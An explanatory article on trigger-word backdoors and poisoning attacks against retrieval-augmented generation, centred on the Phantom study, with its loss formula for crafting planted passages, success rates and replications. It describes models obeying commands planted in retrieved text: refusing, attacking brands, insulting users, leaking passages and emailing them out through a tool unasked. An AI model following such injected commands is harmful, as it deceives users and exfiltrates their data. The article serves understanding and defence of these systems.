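# Trigger-word backdoors in retrieval-augmented generation: how one common word can change a system's answers

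## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where a backdoor can sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A search program looks through a store of documents for relevant text, and then a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses that text to write an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They objected that developers could not easily correct or extend what a language model on its own had learned in training, whereas a document is easy to edit. Companies now use RAG for web search, customer service and assistants that answer from a person's own files.

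The store is easy to edit, but anyone who can add text to it can also influence the system's answers. One way to abuse such a system is a trigger-word backdoor. The system behaves normally until a user's question contains a chosen word, such as "iPhone", and then does what the attacker wants. Where the backdoor can sit depends on how the system gets from the question to the answer.

### From the question to the answer

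Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, "How long does an iPhone battery last?" Before the question arrives, the operator has collected the documents that the system searches, called its knowledge base, and cut them into passages, which are fixed-size pieces that the system indexes and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. After this step the system works only with passages, so if a document opens with a warning that it is satire, a passage from the middle won't include the warning.

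A search model called the retriever then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Lewis and colleagues took their retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which used 768 numbers per passage. Karpukhin and colleagues trained it on questions paired with passages that answer them, so it can match by meaning as well as by wording. For example, a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can find a passage that has only the word "villain".

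When the customer's question comes in, the retriever makes an embedding of that too, and scores every passage against it with a dot product:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the query, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are the two halves of the retriever, which compute their embeddings. To take the dot product, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. With made-up embeddings of three numbers, let the battery question be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). A passage on phone batteries at (0.8, 0.5, 0.0) scores 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.92, and a passage on apple orchards at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.26. (Larger numbers in an embedding can push the score up by themselves. Some systems use cosine similarity instead, which cancels the length of the lists and compares only their direction.)

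The formula combines the query and passage embeddings only in the last step, so the operator can compute all the passage embeddings in advance. Because a passage has the same embedding for every query, a trigger word like "iPhone" can affect the search only by shifting the query's embedding.

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, the top-k, and drops the rest. Experiments often set k to 5. No fixed score guarantees a place, because selection depends on how a passage's score compares with the others for that question. In the original design by Lewis and colleagues, the language model, or generator, processed the retrieved passages one at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler arrangement of later chat systems, where software pastes the top-k passages, the operator's standing instructions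 and the user's question into a single prompt. The generator writes its answer from that prompt, so a sentence in one passage can affect how it handles all the other passages.

The generator does not receive the embeddings, the scores, or the millions of passages that ranked too low to be retrieved. A passage that ranked fifth because of an unusual combination of words looks the same in the prompt as one that ranked fifth because it was relevant. The prompt also doesn't include who wrote a passage or when it entered the knowledge base, unless the operator adds those details.

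Some systems instead search a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts, and need no embeddings (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*).

### What makes it a backdoor, and where it can sit

A backdoor has to make the system do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the query is about, and otherwise let the system behave as if there had been no attack. The second condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because an operator who tests the assistant on a hundred questions about printers, none containing the trigger, will see only normal answers.

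In older work on image classifiers, the attacker typically had to put the trigger into the input. Chaudhari and colleagues instead used natural triggers, words that users type anyway, such as the names of brands and celebrities. Their planted document was retrieved for queries containing a trigger word such as "iPhone", so the attacker didn't need to interfere with the conversation.

The backdoor can be in a planted document, in the retriever's weights or in the generator's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

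Planting a document requires the least access. The attacker needs a way to get text into the knowledge base, and there are many. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions edits to Wikipedia, websites that the system collects from, and insiders at a company. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an assistant that indexes the files on a personal computer, where a spam email might be enough to deliver the document. The attacker does not have to read the rest of the knowledge base or alter either model. Knowing which retriever the system uses helps a good deal, though, and many retrievers are free to download.

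To put a backdoor into the retriever's weights, an attacker must tamper with its training data or persuade the operator to install a doctored copy. The retriever chooses passages but writes no text, so the backdoor can only affect which passages it chooses. The knowledge base must therefore also contain a passage that serves the attacker's purpose.

To plant a backdoor in the generator's weights, an attacker needs the same sort of access, but to a different model. The backdoor can work even when every retrieved passage is clean. Chaudhari and colleagues list several kinds of language-model training data into which earlier researchers had put poisoned examples: the initial training text, the later examples of how to follow instructions, and the human ratings used to refine a model's behaviour. They also cite evidence that a backdoor can survive subsequent safety training.

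Zou and colleagues think this access to weights can be hard to get when the model comes from a company like Meta or Google. Vassilev warns, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that open models make backdoor poisoning possible. Although getting at a large company's training run is difficult, anyone can take an openly released model, train it further and upload the result. The operators at risk are then those who install copies of uncertain origin.

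The repair also depends on where the backdoor is. Deleting a planted document and its index entry removes that backdoor. If the backdoor is in the model's weights, the operator has to replace or retrain the model, because cleaning the knowledge base does not change the weights.

### Query-specific poisoning and indirect prompt injection

An attacker can also plant documents without using a trigger. In query-specific poisoning, the attacker picks one question beforehand and plants text to change its answer. Zou and colleagues give the example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with "Tim Cook" as the answer the attacker wants.

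Zou and colleagues worked out that planted text must both reach the top-k for the chosen question and lead the generator to the wrong answer once it is there. When they planted documents that merely repeated the question, these filled the top-k every time but produced the intended wrong answer in only 3% of cases. Text that met both conditions produced it in 97% of cases, with five planted documents per question among 2.7 million ordinary ones. Both results are for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

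The 97% dates from 2024 and was measured on PaLM 2, a Google model that is long out of date. Two groups have since repeated the attack on the same collection under other conditions. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, measured 67% with GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator and fifty retrieved passages instead of five. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, allowed only one planted document per question and measured 34% with Llama-3.1-8B. A more persuasive kind of document, which Zhao and colleagues designed, reached 82% in the same test, so the lower results don't show that the danger is fading. Both groups used generators from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how the newest models would do.

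Query-specific poisoning is limited by its narrow aim. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a planted document that worked for its chosen question but failed on a similar one. When asked whether we are living in the 19th century, the system still correctly answered "no". To damage a brand this way, an attacker would have to foresee the questions customers ask about it, whereas with a trigger word the attacker only has to foresee that those questions will include the brand's name.

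In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read during a task, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrates this with an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, which GPT-4 received through a mock search engine. Munir and colleagues distinguish injection from poisoning by whether the text contains an instruction or a false fact.

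These labels are easy to mix up because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Trigger-word" and "query-specific" describe when the system retrieves a planted document, while "instruction" and "false fact" describe how the document affects the generator. Any label from the first pair can be combined with any from the second. For example, Zou and colleagues also tested an instruction aimed at a single question, which succeeded in 62% of cases on Natural Questions.

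Chaudhari and colleagues' document combines a trigger with an instruction. One part of the passage makes it more similar to queries that contain the trigger and less similar to all others. Another part tells the generator what to do, such as decline to answer. Both parts must fit in one passage, because the system would split a longer text and might retrieve only half of it. An instruction suits a trigger better than a false fact does, because it can apply to different questions that contain the trigger. If the trigger is "iPhone", a false claim about battery life doesn't help the attacker when a customer asks about the price, but an instruction to decline applies to both questions.

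### How researchers measure a backdoor

Four rates describe how well a backdoor works.

| Measure | Queries in the test | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Contain the trigger | The system does what the attacker wanted |
| Retrieval failure rate | Contain the trigger | The planted document misses the top-k |
| Baseline rate | Contain the trigger, but nobody has attacked the system | The system shows the same behaviour anyway |
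| False activation rate | Do not contain the trigger | The backdoor takes effect all the same |

For query-specific poisoning, which has no trigger, the attack success rate is the share of chosen questions that get the wanted answer.

An attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate when no document is planted. In one of the 2024 tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, a planted document was meant to make Google's small Gemma-7B model decline any question that mentioned Spotify. The model declined 66.7% of these questions with the document and 57.3% without it, a difference of about seven refusals over 75 queries. The baseline was high because RAG systems often decline when the retrieved passages do not answer the question. By contrast, the attack accounts for all of the hostile opinions the same model produced about Amazon, which appeared in response to 82.7% of queries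 under attack and none without it.

The measures are connected. Let r be the retrieval failure rate, b the baseline rate, and g the share of successes among queries for which the planted document did reach the top-k. If the system behaves normally whenever the document misses the top-k, then

attack success rate = (1 − r) × g + r × b

The last term counts failed attacks that the tester recorded as successes. These occur in practice. For the trigger "iPhone" and the smaller Gemma-2B model, Chaudhari and colleagues report refusals on 93.3% of queries, although the planted document reached the top-k on only 90.7%. If both percentages refer to the same 75 queries, the document did not cause at least two of the refusals.

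A backdoor is supposed to stay inactive when its trigger is absent, but false activation gets less attention than it should. If one question in a thousand contains the trigger and the false activation rate is 1%, then out of 100,000 questions, 100 contain the trigger and about 1,000 others activate the backdoor by accident. Most complaints would come from people who had never typed the trigger word, and the operator would probably notice. Chaudhari and colleagues show one query without the trigger that doesn't retrieve their document, but they give no rate. Zhao and colleagues tested their query-specific attack on 100 unrelated queries, and none retrieved the planted document. This is a better check, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%, or some 3,000 false activations in 100,000 questions.

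## One planted document that answers to the word "iPhone"

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to create a backdoor by planting a single document, without changing either model. They first posted their attack, called Phantom, in May 2024 and later changed the paper's subtitle from *General Trigger Attacks* to *General Backdoor Attacks*. The results below come from the earlier version.

### What the attacker has to work with

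The attacker chooses an ordinary word, such as "iPhone", as the trigger and gets one document into the knowledge base without controlling the computer that stores the knowledge base. That one document has to work for every question containing the trigger, which is harder than changing the answer to a single known question.

In the main tests, though, Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker has full copies of the retriever and the generator. This "white-box access" lets the attacker calculate how a small change to the document would change the retriever's score or the generator's answer. The assumption can be realistic because training a model is expensive, so many developers build on published ones.

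The planted passage contains text that gets it retrieved and a command to the generator in ordinary English. If the command alone doesn't work well enough, the attacker can add a computed string to make the generator more likely to obey.

### Reaching the top-k only when the trigger is present

Repeating the word "iPhone" throughout a passage does not get the passage retrieved. Chaudhari and colleagues instead expressed what they wanted from the retriever as a formula and used a program to search for text that satisfied it.

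They took n queries without the trigger, on any subjects, and made a copy of each with the trigger added at the end. The program then looked for the passage p with the lowest value of

L(p) = (1/n) × Σ [ sim(q_j, p) − sim(q_j + t, p) ]

Here q_j is one of the original queries, t is the trigger, and q_j + t is the copy with the trigger added. The passage's score is sim(q_j, p) for the original query and sim(q_j + t, p) for the copy. The attacker wants to minimize L, so the first score should be low and the second, which is subtracted, should be high. The sum and the 1/n average the difference over all the queries.

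The made-up embeddings from the battery example show how this can work. Suppose "How long does a battery last?" has the embedding (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), and adding "iPhone" moves it to (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The ordinary passage on phone batteries, at (0.8, 0.5, 0.0), scores 0.81 without the word and 0.92 with it. If an attacker plants a passage at (2.0, −2.0, 0.0), it scores 0.40 without the word and 1.00 with it. The planted passage therefore outranks the ordinary one only when the query includes "iPhone". For this one query, L is 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60.

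If the retriever uses dot products, the formula can be rearranged:

L(p) = −E_P(p) · d

where d is the average change in a query's embedding when the trigger is added. In the example d is (0.2, −0.1, 0.0), and multiplying it out gives −0.60 again. The subject of the question has dropped out, because each query appears once with the trigger and once without. Whatever "battery" contributes to the score, it contributes to both terms. This is why a single passage has a chance of working for questions about batteries, prices and repairs alike. All it has to match is the shift that the word itself produces.

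The formula also leaves out the rest of the knowledge base, so an attacker can use it without reading the other documents, but a low L doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. A passage at (3.0, −1.0, 0.0) would have an L of −0.70, which is better than −0.60. But it would score 1.60 on the battery question without "iPhone", well above the ordinary passage's 0.81, so the backdoor would activate falsely. A passage can also score much higher with the trigger than without it and still miss the top-k. To check for both failures, researchers have to run the search and count how often the passage is retrieved with and without the trigger.

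The program finds the text by replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the retriever's weights to estimate which replacement will lower L the most. L does not measure whether a person could read the result.

### What happens after retrieval

Once the passage is in the prompt, everything depends on whether the generator follows the command. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this on four small open models: Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from Google, Llama3-8B from Meta, and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. (The number in each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has.)

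A plain command was enough to make all four models refuse to answer. It was also enough to make Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B give hostile opinions about a brand or a person, but it worked less often on the other two. With the command alone, Vicuna-7B gave hostile answers to between 17.3% and 68.0% of queries, depending on the trigger, and Gemma-7B to between 40.0% and 50.7%. With the computed string added, both models gave hostile answers to more than 80% of queries for every trigger.

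The string is therefore not always necessary. An attacker without a copy of the generator can't compute a string for it but can still write a command in English, and for some models and aims the command alone was enough.

### The results for "iPhone", and how many refusals were normal

The knowledge base was MS MARCO, a collection with more than 8 million passages and about 1 million real user queries. The retriever was Contriever, which anyone can download, and it passed the top five passages to the generator. For each trigger, Chaudhari and colleagues picked 25 queries in which the trigger occurs naturally, which is a fairer test than reusing the artificial queries with a word added at the end. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

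For the trigger "iPhone", the planted document was one passage among eight million, and it ranked in the top five for 90.7% of the queries it was meant for. The table shows how often each generator refused to answer.

| Generator | Refusals without the attack | Refusals with the attack | Share of normally answered queries that became refusals (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52.0% | 93.3% | 86% |
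| Vicuna-7B | 13.3% | 88.0% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3% | 80.0% | 61% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.7% | 74.6% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If b is the refusal rate without the attack and a is the rate with it, and both tests used the same queries, then under attack the system refused at least (a − b) / (1 − b) of the queries it would otherwise have answered.

Gemma-2B has the highest refusal rate under attack, but it already refused more than half of the iPhone questions without the attack. After correction for these baseline refusals, it is level with Vicuna-7B, which has a lower raw rate. Llama3-8B has the lowest raw rate but overtakes Gemma-7B after the correction. Ranking the models by the "with the attack" column therefore gives the wrong order.

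With the trigger "Spotify", the attack raised Vicuna-7B's refusal rate from 16.0% to 100.0%, but Gemma-7B's only slightly. The retriever can't have caused this difference, because it ranked the planted document in the top five for every Spotify query, so Gemma-7B also had the command in its prompt each time.

Chaudhari and colleagues think refusal is an easy goal for an attack because RAG systems already tend to decline questions. The same tendency could also produce refusals that the planted command didn't cause. When a planted passage enters the top five, it pushes out the passage that would have ranked fifth. If that passage contained the answer, the generator might refuse for lack of information. Chaudhari and colleagues compared their document only with no planted document, so some of the extra refusals could come from this displacement. A good control would be a planted passage that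 is retrieved in the same way but contains no command. The effect is probably small, since four other passages remain in the prompt.

They also tested refusals with Vicuna-7B on two other question collections, but gave no baseline for either. With the trigger "Olympics", the model refused 93.3% of Natural Questions queries, although the planted document was missing from the top five results for 16.7%. If both figures describe the same queries, the attack failed on at least one in ten but was counted as a success.

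### Hostile opinions have a cleaner baseline

The results for hostile opinions don't have this problem. The triggers were "Amazon", "LeBron James" (the basketball player) and "Xbox". Without an attack, none of the four generators gave any hostile answers of the kind the attacker wanted. With the document planted, the rate of such answers ranged from 80.0% to 96.0% across the twelve combinations of trigger and generator.

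Because the baseline is zero, the earlier formula for the attack success rate reduces to (1 − r) × g, which can be solved for g, the share of attacks that succeed once the document is in the top five. For "LeBron James", the document missed the top five on 4.0% of queries, and Llama3-8B gave hostile answers on 96.0%, so g is 100%. For "Amazon" and "Xbox", g is about 97% and 96% with the same model. Across all four generators, g is never below roughly 85%. These models usually followed a command in a retrieved passage, and with Llama3-8B, nearly all the failed attacks failed because the document was not retrieved.

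A zero baseline is also unsurprising, because nearly all the example answers that Chaudhari and colleagues print open with a fixed statement of hatred for the trigger, and no normal system would begin an answer about Xbox that way. After that opening, Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B tended to go on with insults about the company or person, while Gemma-7B tended to stop or refuse to answer the question. Llama3-8B often went on to answer the question helpfully. A user who sees a statement of hatred for Amazon followed by a helpful answer will think the assistant is broken, but probably won't think worse of Amazon.

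The 80% to 96% result is therefore strong evidence that one document can control how an answer begins, but weaker evidence that the attack would damage a brand's reputation. A subtler attack, in which the assistant mildly criticizes the brand in fluent prose, would be more worrying and harder to count.

### Insults, leaked passages and an unrequested email

Chaudhari and colleagues tried several other aims, with more mixed results. When the trigger was "BMW", they got Vicuna-7B to insult the user on 52.0% of queries and Llama3-8B to threaten the user on 28.0%. They judged these answers by hand because insults come in many forms. A plain command had a 0.0% success rate in both cases, so the models' safety training blocked such answers until the attacker used a string computed to defeat it.

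Another aim was to make the generator copy out the passages it had retrieved. Vicuna-7B repeated large portions word for word, while the Llama and Gemma models repeated much less. On its own this is a modest leak, because when an assistant searches a person's own files, that person is usually the one who sees the copied text.

The attack becomes serious when the system can send text elsewhere. In a separate test, the operator's standing instructions gave Llama3-8B access to an email tool. The planted document, triggered by "Marilyn Monroe", contained a command to email the retrieved passages to an outside address. Although no user had asked for an email, the model used the tool correctly on 54.7% of queries with a plain command and on 64.0% with the computed string added. The difference is small, so the attacker hardly needed to study the generator for this aim, too. Sending an email is a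 normal task for an assistant, unlike insulting a user, which goes against the model's safety training.

### How far the results carry

Twenty-five queries per trigger is a small sample. Three runs make 75 trials, so the 74.6% for Llama3-8B would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and more if the runs shared the same questions. Some results also varied a lot between runs. For "Amazon" with Gemma-2B, the average was 20 hostile answers out of 25, with a standard deviation of 5.

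The small sample doesn't seem to have inflated the attack's success rate, however. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated three of the Vicuna-7B tests with 75 queries per run. The success rate rose from 88.0% to 92.8% for "iPhone" but fell from 97.3% to 95.9% for "Netflix" and from 88.0% to 86.2% for "Xbox".

The choice of triggers is a bigger concern. The attack experiments used thirteen triggers in total, and when the same group tried 198 words on the retriever alone, about half worked at most once. "iPhone" is a trigger that works well, so one can't apply its figures to a brand picked at random.

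The number of retrieved passages also affected the results, in a way that is hard to explain. With Gemma-2B and the trigger "Xbox", 66.7% of answers were hostile when the system retrieved three passages, 88.0% with five and 70.7% with ten. The system failed to retrieve the planted document on 16.0%, 10.7% and 6.7% of queries respectively, so the drop at ten must come from the generator. Perhaps a command has less influence among nine other passages than among four, but that wouldn't explain the low figure at three. "LeBron James" also peaked at five, and "Amazon" hardly changed. The main experiments used five passages, the setting with the highest rate of hostile answers for two of the three triggers.

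Contriever may be an unusually easy target, since its makers trained it without question-answer pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked two retrievers trained on such pairs, again with full access to the weights. The table gives the share of queries containing the trigger word for which the planted document was not among the top five results.

| Retriever | "Xbox" | "Netflix" | "LeBron James" |
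|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 10.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 48% | 40% | 6.7% |
| The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues | 36.7% | 29.3% | 62% |

In five of the six new combinations, the planted document failed at least 29% of the time. The attack still worked for enough queries to be a problem for an operator, but in the main results it had almost always worked. In each case the attacker could practise on the exact retriever the system used, and success rates fell much further without that access.

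### An independent test that found nothing

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a range of published attacks and compared them under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They measured a success rate of zero for Phantom on all five of their standard datasets, although they describe their reproduction as faithful.

As in the original, they used Contriever and retrieved five passages, but the generator was GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and the system ranked passages by cosine similarity. They used only questions that the system answers when nobody has attacked it, which removes the baseline problem.

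The generator is a more likely cause of the zero than the stricter choice of questions. Chaudhari and colleagues had much less success with GPT-4 than with the small open models, and if a generator doesn't follow the command, it doesn't matter how often the document is retrieved. The choice of questions can't explain the zero alone, because the iPhone results above stay between 61% and 86% even after correction for normal refusals.

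The similarity measure may also have played a part, since Zhang and colleagues found that systems using the dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. In the battery example, the planted passage at (2.0, −2.0, 0.0) beat the ordinary one by 1.00 to 0.92 when the query contained "iPhone". It won because its embedding is about three times as long as the ordinary passage's, despite pointing in a rather different direction from the query. Cosine similarity ignores length and gives the planted passage 0.36 and the ordinary one 0.99. An attacker who knows that the system uses cosine similarity can put that measure into L from the start, but then has to find a passage that wins on direction alone.

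With a baseline of zero, an overall rate of zero means that the document was never retrieved, that it never worked when it was, or some mixture of the two. The difference matters to an operator because switching to a generator that follows retrieved text more readily would be harmless if the retriever kept the document out, but could bring the backdoor back if only GPT-4o-mini was blocking it.

The two sets of results are compatible, because no combination of retriever, similarity measure and generator appears in both. Chaudhari and colleagues showed that the attack can work very well against a system made of small open models from 2024, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the same recipe can fail completely against another system of about the same age. Neither result gives a rate for the generators that companies use in late 2026. To get one, an operator would have to plant a harmless test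 document and measure separately how often the system retrieves it and how often the generator follows its instructions.

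## Why a common word can act as a trigger

"iPhone" worked well as a trigger in the tests above, but many other words failed. Planting a document doesn't change how the retriever computes embeddings, so a word is usable only if it already moves a query's embedding far enough. In an appendix, Chaudhari and colleagues worked out how far the embedding must move and found a way to guess whether a word will work before writing the document to be planted.

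### The condition a trigger has to meet

To reach the top-k for a query q, a planted passage has to beat the lowest-scoring passage that would otherwise get in. Call that passage's score s(q), the cutoff. A word can serve as a trigger if some passage has an embedding v such that

E_Q(q) · v > s(q) for every query q that contains the word

E_Q(q) · v < s(q) for every query q that does not

An attacker can live with some exceptions, as the results for "iPhone" showed.

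Each query has its own cutoff, which is high when the knowledge base contains many good passages on the subject. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, a study of nine retrievers, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) start from the same cutoff but drop it from their formula because an attacker who can't read the knowledge base can't calculate it. Chaudhari and colleagues replace it with one fixed number. With a fixed cutoff, the condition becomes linear separability, which means that a flat boundary in the embedding space separates all the queries that contain the word from all the others.

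Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure how closely a text relates to the trigger word, to batteries, and to anything else. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such labels.) Suppose also that the cutoff is 0.55 and the attacker plants a passage at (1, 0, 0), which relates only to the trigger word.

| Question about batteries | Embedding | Score of the planted passage | In the top-k? |
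|---|---|---|---|
| With "iPhone" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | Yes |
| With a weak word | (0.15, 0.989, 0) | 0.15 | No |
| With neither | (0.1, 0.995, 0) | 0.10 | No |

"iPhone" raises the score by 0.50, enough to cross the cutoff. The weak word raises it by only 0.05.

The attacker could try to make the weak word work by moving the passage towards batteries. At (0.9, 0.44, 0), the passage scores 0.57 on the battery question with the weak word and 0.53 on the one without, so the cutoff now falls between them. But this works only for questions about batteries, and a usable trigger has to lift the passage above the cutoff whatever the question is about. The passage scores only about 0.14 on a question that contains the weak word but is about something else, at (0.15, 0, 0.989). With "iPhone", the original passage at (1, 0, 0) also scores 0.60 on a question about another subject, at (0.6, 0, 0.8).

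All the embeddings in this example have a length of about 1. If the retriever uses dot products, the attacker can also look for a passage with a longer embedding. At (4, 0, 0), the passage scores 0.60 with the weak word and 0.40 without it, so even the weak word meets the condition. But the margin is small because the extra length multiplies every score by four. A question without either word would activate the backdoor if it lay at 0.14 on the trigger axis instead of 0.10. This option isn't available with cosine similarity, which ignores length. Like Zhang and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif found retrievers that use dot products more vulnerable, and the planted passages that succeeded against them had unusually long embeddings.

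### Why names move a query so far

Many retrievers, including Contriever, learn by contrastive training, which adjusts the model's weights so that the embeddings of related texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart. A name helps a lot in telling texts apart, while a word like "how" helps little.

*Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that contrastive training makes a model put more weight on informative words, supported by experiments with various models and datasets. One measure of informativeness it uses is self-information, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency. A word that appears once in every thousand words has about 10 bits of self-information, and one that appears once in a million has about 20. The paper covers sentence-embedding models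 in general, so its result explains a tendency but can't predict how well a particular trigger will work in a search.

Giving names extra weight is usually sensible, because a shared name probably indicates that two sentences are about the same person, thing or topic. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) compared pairs of sentences and found that related nouns had more effect on how closely related the sentences were than any other part of speech. Among pairs with little in common, only related names had even a moderate correlation with the relatedness score. A retriever that ignored names would therefore search badly, so developers can't remove the weakness simply by training the model to disregard names.

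However, some retrievers rely too much on names. Contriever, for example, gives more weight to matching the name in a question than to answering it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used 250 questions per test, based on facts in Wikipedia articles such as where a person was born, and compared two passages for each question that differed in one respect. In one test, both passages mentioned the person or thing in the question, but only one contained the answer. Two retrievers from the Dragon family clearly gave the passage with the answer a higher score on average, but Contriever did not.

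The exact form of the name matters too. Fayyaz and colleagues found that scores were higher when the question and the passage used the same form, such as "NYC" in both, than when one used "NYC" and the other "New York City". They report t-statistics, which are the average difference divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance here, and the eight comparisons they print for two retrievers range from 4.6 to 22.0. The preference is therefore very consistent, but these figures don't measure how many places a passage moves in the ranking because of it.

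A document aimed at the word "iPhone" might therefore not be retrieved for a question about "Apple's phone", although Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) studies the preference for literal matches, and three related biases, in systems that rewrite the user's question before searching. Rewriting could accidentally remove a trigger word from a question or add one.

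### Why repeating the word is not enough

Chaudhari and colleagues wrote passages by hand that repeated a trigger ("Xbox", "LeBron James" or "Netflix") and ended with the command to the generator. None of these passages reached the top five, even though retrievers put so much weight on names.

Their explanation is that a well-trained retriever responds to the overall meaning of a passage. In the example above, the passage at (1, 0, 0) relates only to the trigger, but a real passage also contains a command, and a string of repeated words doesn't read like anything a person would write about iPhones. Suppose these differences move the embedding to (0.7, 0, 0.714). The passage then scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on the "iPhone" question, well below the cutoff of 0.55, even though its text is mostly the word "iPhone".

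Fayyaz and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by comparing a single sentence that answered the question with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, from which they had removed any further mention of the name. The retrievers scored the single sentence higher. A retriever compresses a whole passage into one embedding, which Contriever does by averaging over all the tokens, so every unrelated sentence dilutes the part that matches the question.

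The same study also found that scores rose with the number of times a passage mentioned the name, which seems to contradict the failure of repetition. When Fayyaz and colleagues paired a passage that repeated the name but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer among unrelated sentences, Contriever picked the passage with the answer in only 0.4% of cases. The best of the eight retrievers in that test did so in 8%.

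The two results are compatible because the passages faced different competition. In the test by Fayyaz and colleagues, the repetitive passage had to outscore one diluted passage. In the test by Chaudhari and colleagues, it had to outscore the fifth-best passage out of more than eight million. Ben-Tov and Sharif searched a version of the same collection for the words "Apple", "iOS" and "iPhone" and found them in about 115,000 passages, though some of those may be about fruit. An ordinary passage on iPhone batteries contains both the name and the topic, so in the example it could lie at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same point as the question, and score 1.00. Five such passages would raise the cutoff to 1.00 and shut out even the ideal planted passage, which scores 0.60. The fixed cutoff leaves out this effect, so it makes popular subjects look easier to attack than they are.

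An attacker can also copy whole questions into the planted text. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages filled with real questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter. On new questions about the subject, this failed against most of their retrievers but worked against Contriever. Chaudhari and colleagues also used Contriever as their main retriever, and the failure of a repeated word in their work doesn't mean that it resists crude methods in general. Copied questions contain the topics that users ask about, while a name alone doesn't, and ten passages have more chances to be retrieved than one.

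Crude copying is more dangerous in a small knowledge base. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each question in a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. On questions with at least eight usable words, planted documents reached the top ten 39.5% of the time when they shared two randomly chosen words with the question, and 89.5% of the time when they shared four. Their system combined a keyword search with an older statistical method, so the result may not carry over to retrievers like Contriever, but repetition could still work against a company with a few thousand documents.

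Sung and colleagues also tested how an appended command affects the retrieval of a planted document, using BGE-small, a small modern retriever. Documents containing the full question reached the top ten for every question. Adding the command lowered this to 98.8% on a medical collection and made no difference on the scientific one. So a command doesn't necessarily prevent the retrieval of a passage that otherwise matches very well. Chaudhari and colleagues always included the command in their repetitive passages, so it would take a run without it to show whether the command or the lack of a topic kept those passages from being retrieved.

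### A test on 198 words

Chaudhari and colleagues tested 198 words from the user queries in MS MARCO to find out which ones meet the condition. For each word, they picked 50 queries that contained it and 50 that did not, then trained a linear model to tell the two groups apart. The model did so almost perfectly for nearly every word.

The existence of a suitable v is very weak evidence that an attack will work. Most of the retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested use 768 numbers per embedding, so choosing v means choosing 768 numbers to satisfy 100 conditions, one per query. That is nearly always possible, and it would usually be possible even if the queries were split into two groups at random. A boundary that fits 100 known queries may also fail on the next one. Finally, the attacker needs a text whose embedding is close to v, and the linear model can't establish that such a text exists.

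Chaudhari and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups:

distance = ‖ average of E_Q(q) with the word − average of E_Q(q) without it ‖

In the worked example, this distance is 0.54 for "iPhone" and 0.05 for the weak word. One can compute it with only the half of the retriever that embeds queries, without having a knowledge base, embedding any passages or running the attack.

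They then ran the retrieval part of the attack for all 198 words and called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once. About half the words met this threshold. The distance predicted viability reasonably well and was most useful when it was very large or very small. Words with distances in the middle could be viable or not.

However, a word counts as viable if it works more than once, so a word that worked only twice is grouped with "Spotify", for which the planted document reached the top five on every query. The test can help rule out hopeless words, but it doesn't identify the words that work nearly every time.

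The distance also mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its usual subject. Queries containing "iPhone" are mostly about phones, while the 50 queries without the word could be about anything, so part of the distance comes from the difference in topic. The average shift d from the previous section avoids this by comparing each query with a copy that has the word added. It is closer to what the attack exploits and might be the better predictor, but Chaudhari and colleagues don't compare the two measures.

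### Why the list changes with the retriever

A word's distance and its usefulness as a trigger both depend on the retriever. In the earlier table, "LeBron James" was the best of the three triggers against the version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, but the worst against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. A list that ranks words by risk for one retriever could therefore be in nearly the reverse order for another.

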